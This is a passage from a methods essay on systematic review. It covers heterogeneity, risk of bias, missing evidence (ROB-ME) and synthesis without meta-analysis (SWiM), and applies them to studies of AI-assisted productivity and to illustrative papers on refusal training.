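| Companies | 4 | 0.19 | – |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | – |
| Higher risk of bias | 10 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Lower risk of bias | 6 | 0.08 | −0.29 to 0.45 |

On average, AI assistance raises productivity by a third of a standard deviation, but $\tau^2$ is 0.22, which means the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.47. If they follow a normal distribution, AI assistance would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings, so the average alone would be a poor summary.

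Two raters independently judged the risk of bias, using different standard tools for randomised and non-randomised studies, and then settled their disagreements. Common problems included the lack of preregistration and designs in which practice on one task could affect performance on the next. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects. The gap of 0.42 was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but with only 16 effects, the test could easily miss a real difference. The gap is also larger than the overall effect, and the lower-risk studies alone show no clear benefit. It is therefore hard to accept Maier and colleagues' conclusion that their findings are robust regardless of study quality.

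The gap may not be due to bias either, since AI assistance might help more with laboratory tasks, which are short and self-contained. These studies can't separate the two explanations because all seven laboratory results had a high risk of bias and all six lower-risk results came from other settings. Reviewers of safety methods could have the same problem if, for instance, the papers with the weakest judges also tested the smallest models.

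A test of the funnel plot found strong asymmetry, but a procedure that estimates how many studies are missing estimated that none were. Maier and colleagues suggest that real differences between studies may explain the asymmetry. This is plausible, since the laboratory effects were much larger than the rest, but it doesn't rule out publication bias.

The results on learning illustrate the problem with averaging two estimands. In 11 comparisons of students' exam scores, the pooled effect was 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The effect was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam and −0.06 when they couldn't. The pooled effect mixes how well students do with the tool and how much they learned from it, so few readers would find it useful.

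The productivity average also mixes generations of AI. Eleven of the 16 effects have a named language model, which is GPT-3.5 or older in nine cases. The average is therefore weak evidence about current assistants. A pooled estimate for refusal training would go out of date in the same way.

### Recording what is missing

Maier and colleagues included 23 studies and excluded 29 reports that lacked sufficient statistics. When a study was otherwise eligible, they asked its researchers for the necessary data, but none provided it. These exclusions could shift the average effect a lot, or not at all if the missing effects resemble the included ones.

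Page, Sterne and colleagues published *ROB-ME* ("risk of bias due to missing evidence") in 2023, a tool that covers both unpublished studies and results missing from published ones. Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, introduces the tool in its training slides by complaining that reviewers focus too much on funnel plots and too little on the impact of selective reporting.

Reviewers first choose which meta-analyses to assess. They then identify eligible studies with missing results, partly by comparing what the researchers planned with what they reported. *Second-line TKI after first-line immunotherapy-based treatment in advanced HCC*, a review of liver cancer drugs, describes this step as filling in a matrix. Next, the reviewers consider whether whole studies may be missing. According to *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results*,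 a study protocol from nutrition research, signs of this include a search that was not comprehensive and the pattern of the observed results. Based on their answers to a set of questions, the reviewers rate each meta-analysis as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

A matrix for the refusal-training papers might look like this, using the previous section's codes for missing values. Paper 4 is the unpublished experiment, which the reviewers know about because the team confirmed that they had carried out the plan they registered.

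| Paper | Harmful compliance, untreated baseline | Harmful compliance, prompting baseline | Wrongful refusals, untreated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −1 | +9 |
| 2 | −4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 3 | −1 | Not found | +2 |
| 4 | Not reported | Not measured | Not reported |

One result is known to be missing from the average for harmful compliance, which would fall to 4.3 points if that result were zero. The average for wrongful refusals is much less certain. The two reported values average +5.5 points, but if each missing value could be anywhere from 0 to +15, the average of all four could range from about +3 to +10, so a rating of high risk seems right. The comparison with a prompt has only one value, so the reviewers cannot pool it.

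The matrix can't recover a missing value, and the rating doesn't correct the average. The rating also doesn't cover problems with how the included studies were done, such as a judge that misses harmful answers, so reviewers need a separate risk-of-bias assessment. If the safety papers have no registered plans, reviewers will find it harder to tell "not reported" from "not measured". Earlier preprints and the released code may help, for example if the code includes a benchmark that the paper never mentions.

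*Semi-automated assessment of the risk of bias due to missing evidence* (Chiocchia, Holloway and Salanti, 2023) describes a version for network meta-analyses, which is a web application. Reviewers first record, for each pair of treatments, either that they detected no bias or that they suspect bias in favour of one treatment. The assessment then takes into account how much each direct comparison contributes to the network's estimates. This would suit safety methods, because bias in the comparisons between refusal training and the untreated model can also distort an indirect comparison between refusal training and a prompt.

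### Synthesis without an average

*Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* recommends a narrative synthesis instead of pooling when studies differ too much in their interventions, populations, outcomes or designs, or when too few report the key outcomes. *EvalSafetyGap* rejected pooling for such reasons, and also rejected vote counting. It instead examined whether several studies found the same problem under comparable conditions, and which details of the tests might explain apparent disagreements.

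Readers of a narrative synthesis may not be able to see how the reviewers got from the studies to the conclusion. Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues estimate in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (2020) that 32% of health-related reviews of interventions do no meta-analysis, and they say many of these don't describe their methods. Their SWiM guideline has nine reporting items, which include how reviewers grouped the studies, which common measure they used, how they combined the results and how certain they are of the findings.

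SWiM also asks reviewers to match their wording to the question their method addresses. The first three columns below summarise the guideline's list of methods, and the last applies each method to papers 1 to 3.

| Method | Question | Data needed from each paper | Result for papers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | What is the average effect? | Effect and its variance | −5.7 points (random-effects interval −12.1 to 0.8) |
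| Summary of the effects | What are the range and distribution of the observed effects? | Effect | Median −4, range −12 to −1 |
| Combining p-values | Is there an effect in at least one study? | Exact p-value and direction | Yes, p far below 0.001 |
| Vote counting by direction | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Direction | Three reductions out of three, p = 0.25 |

The tiny combined p-value comes mostly from paper 1, and without that paper it would be about 0.04. The method doesn't test whether refusal training works in general, so the combined p-value isn't strong evidence that it does. The vote by direction has the opposite problem, because with only three papers its two-sided p-value can never be below 0.25.

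The methods that need less data are useful when papers report results badly. Some of the 29 reports that Maier and colleagues excluded may have stated whether AI assistance helped or hurt, and a count of effects by direction could have included them. When safety papers give no standard errors, reviewers could at least list the effects, group them by type of baseline and number of tries per prompt, and order them by risk of bias.

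Campbell and colleagues wrote SWiM to make such a synthesis transparent, but following it doesn't make the underlying results more accurate. Reviewers could still group the papers in whatever way makes a method look best. Under SWiM, they should report and justify any change they make to the groups after the protocol, so readers can judge whether the results influenced the change. This only helps if the reviewers published a protocol.
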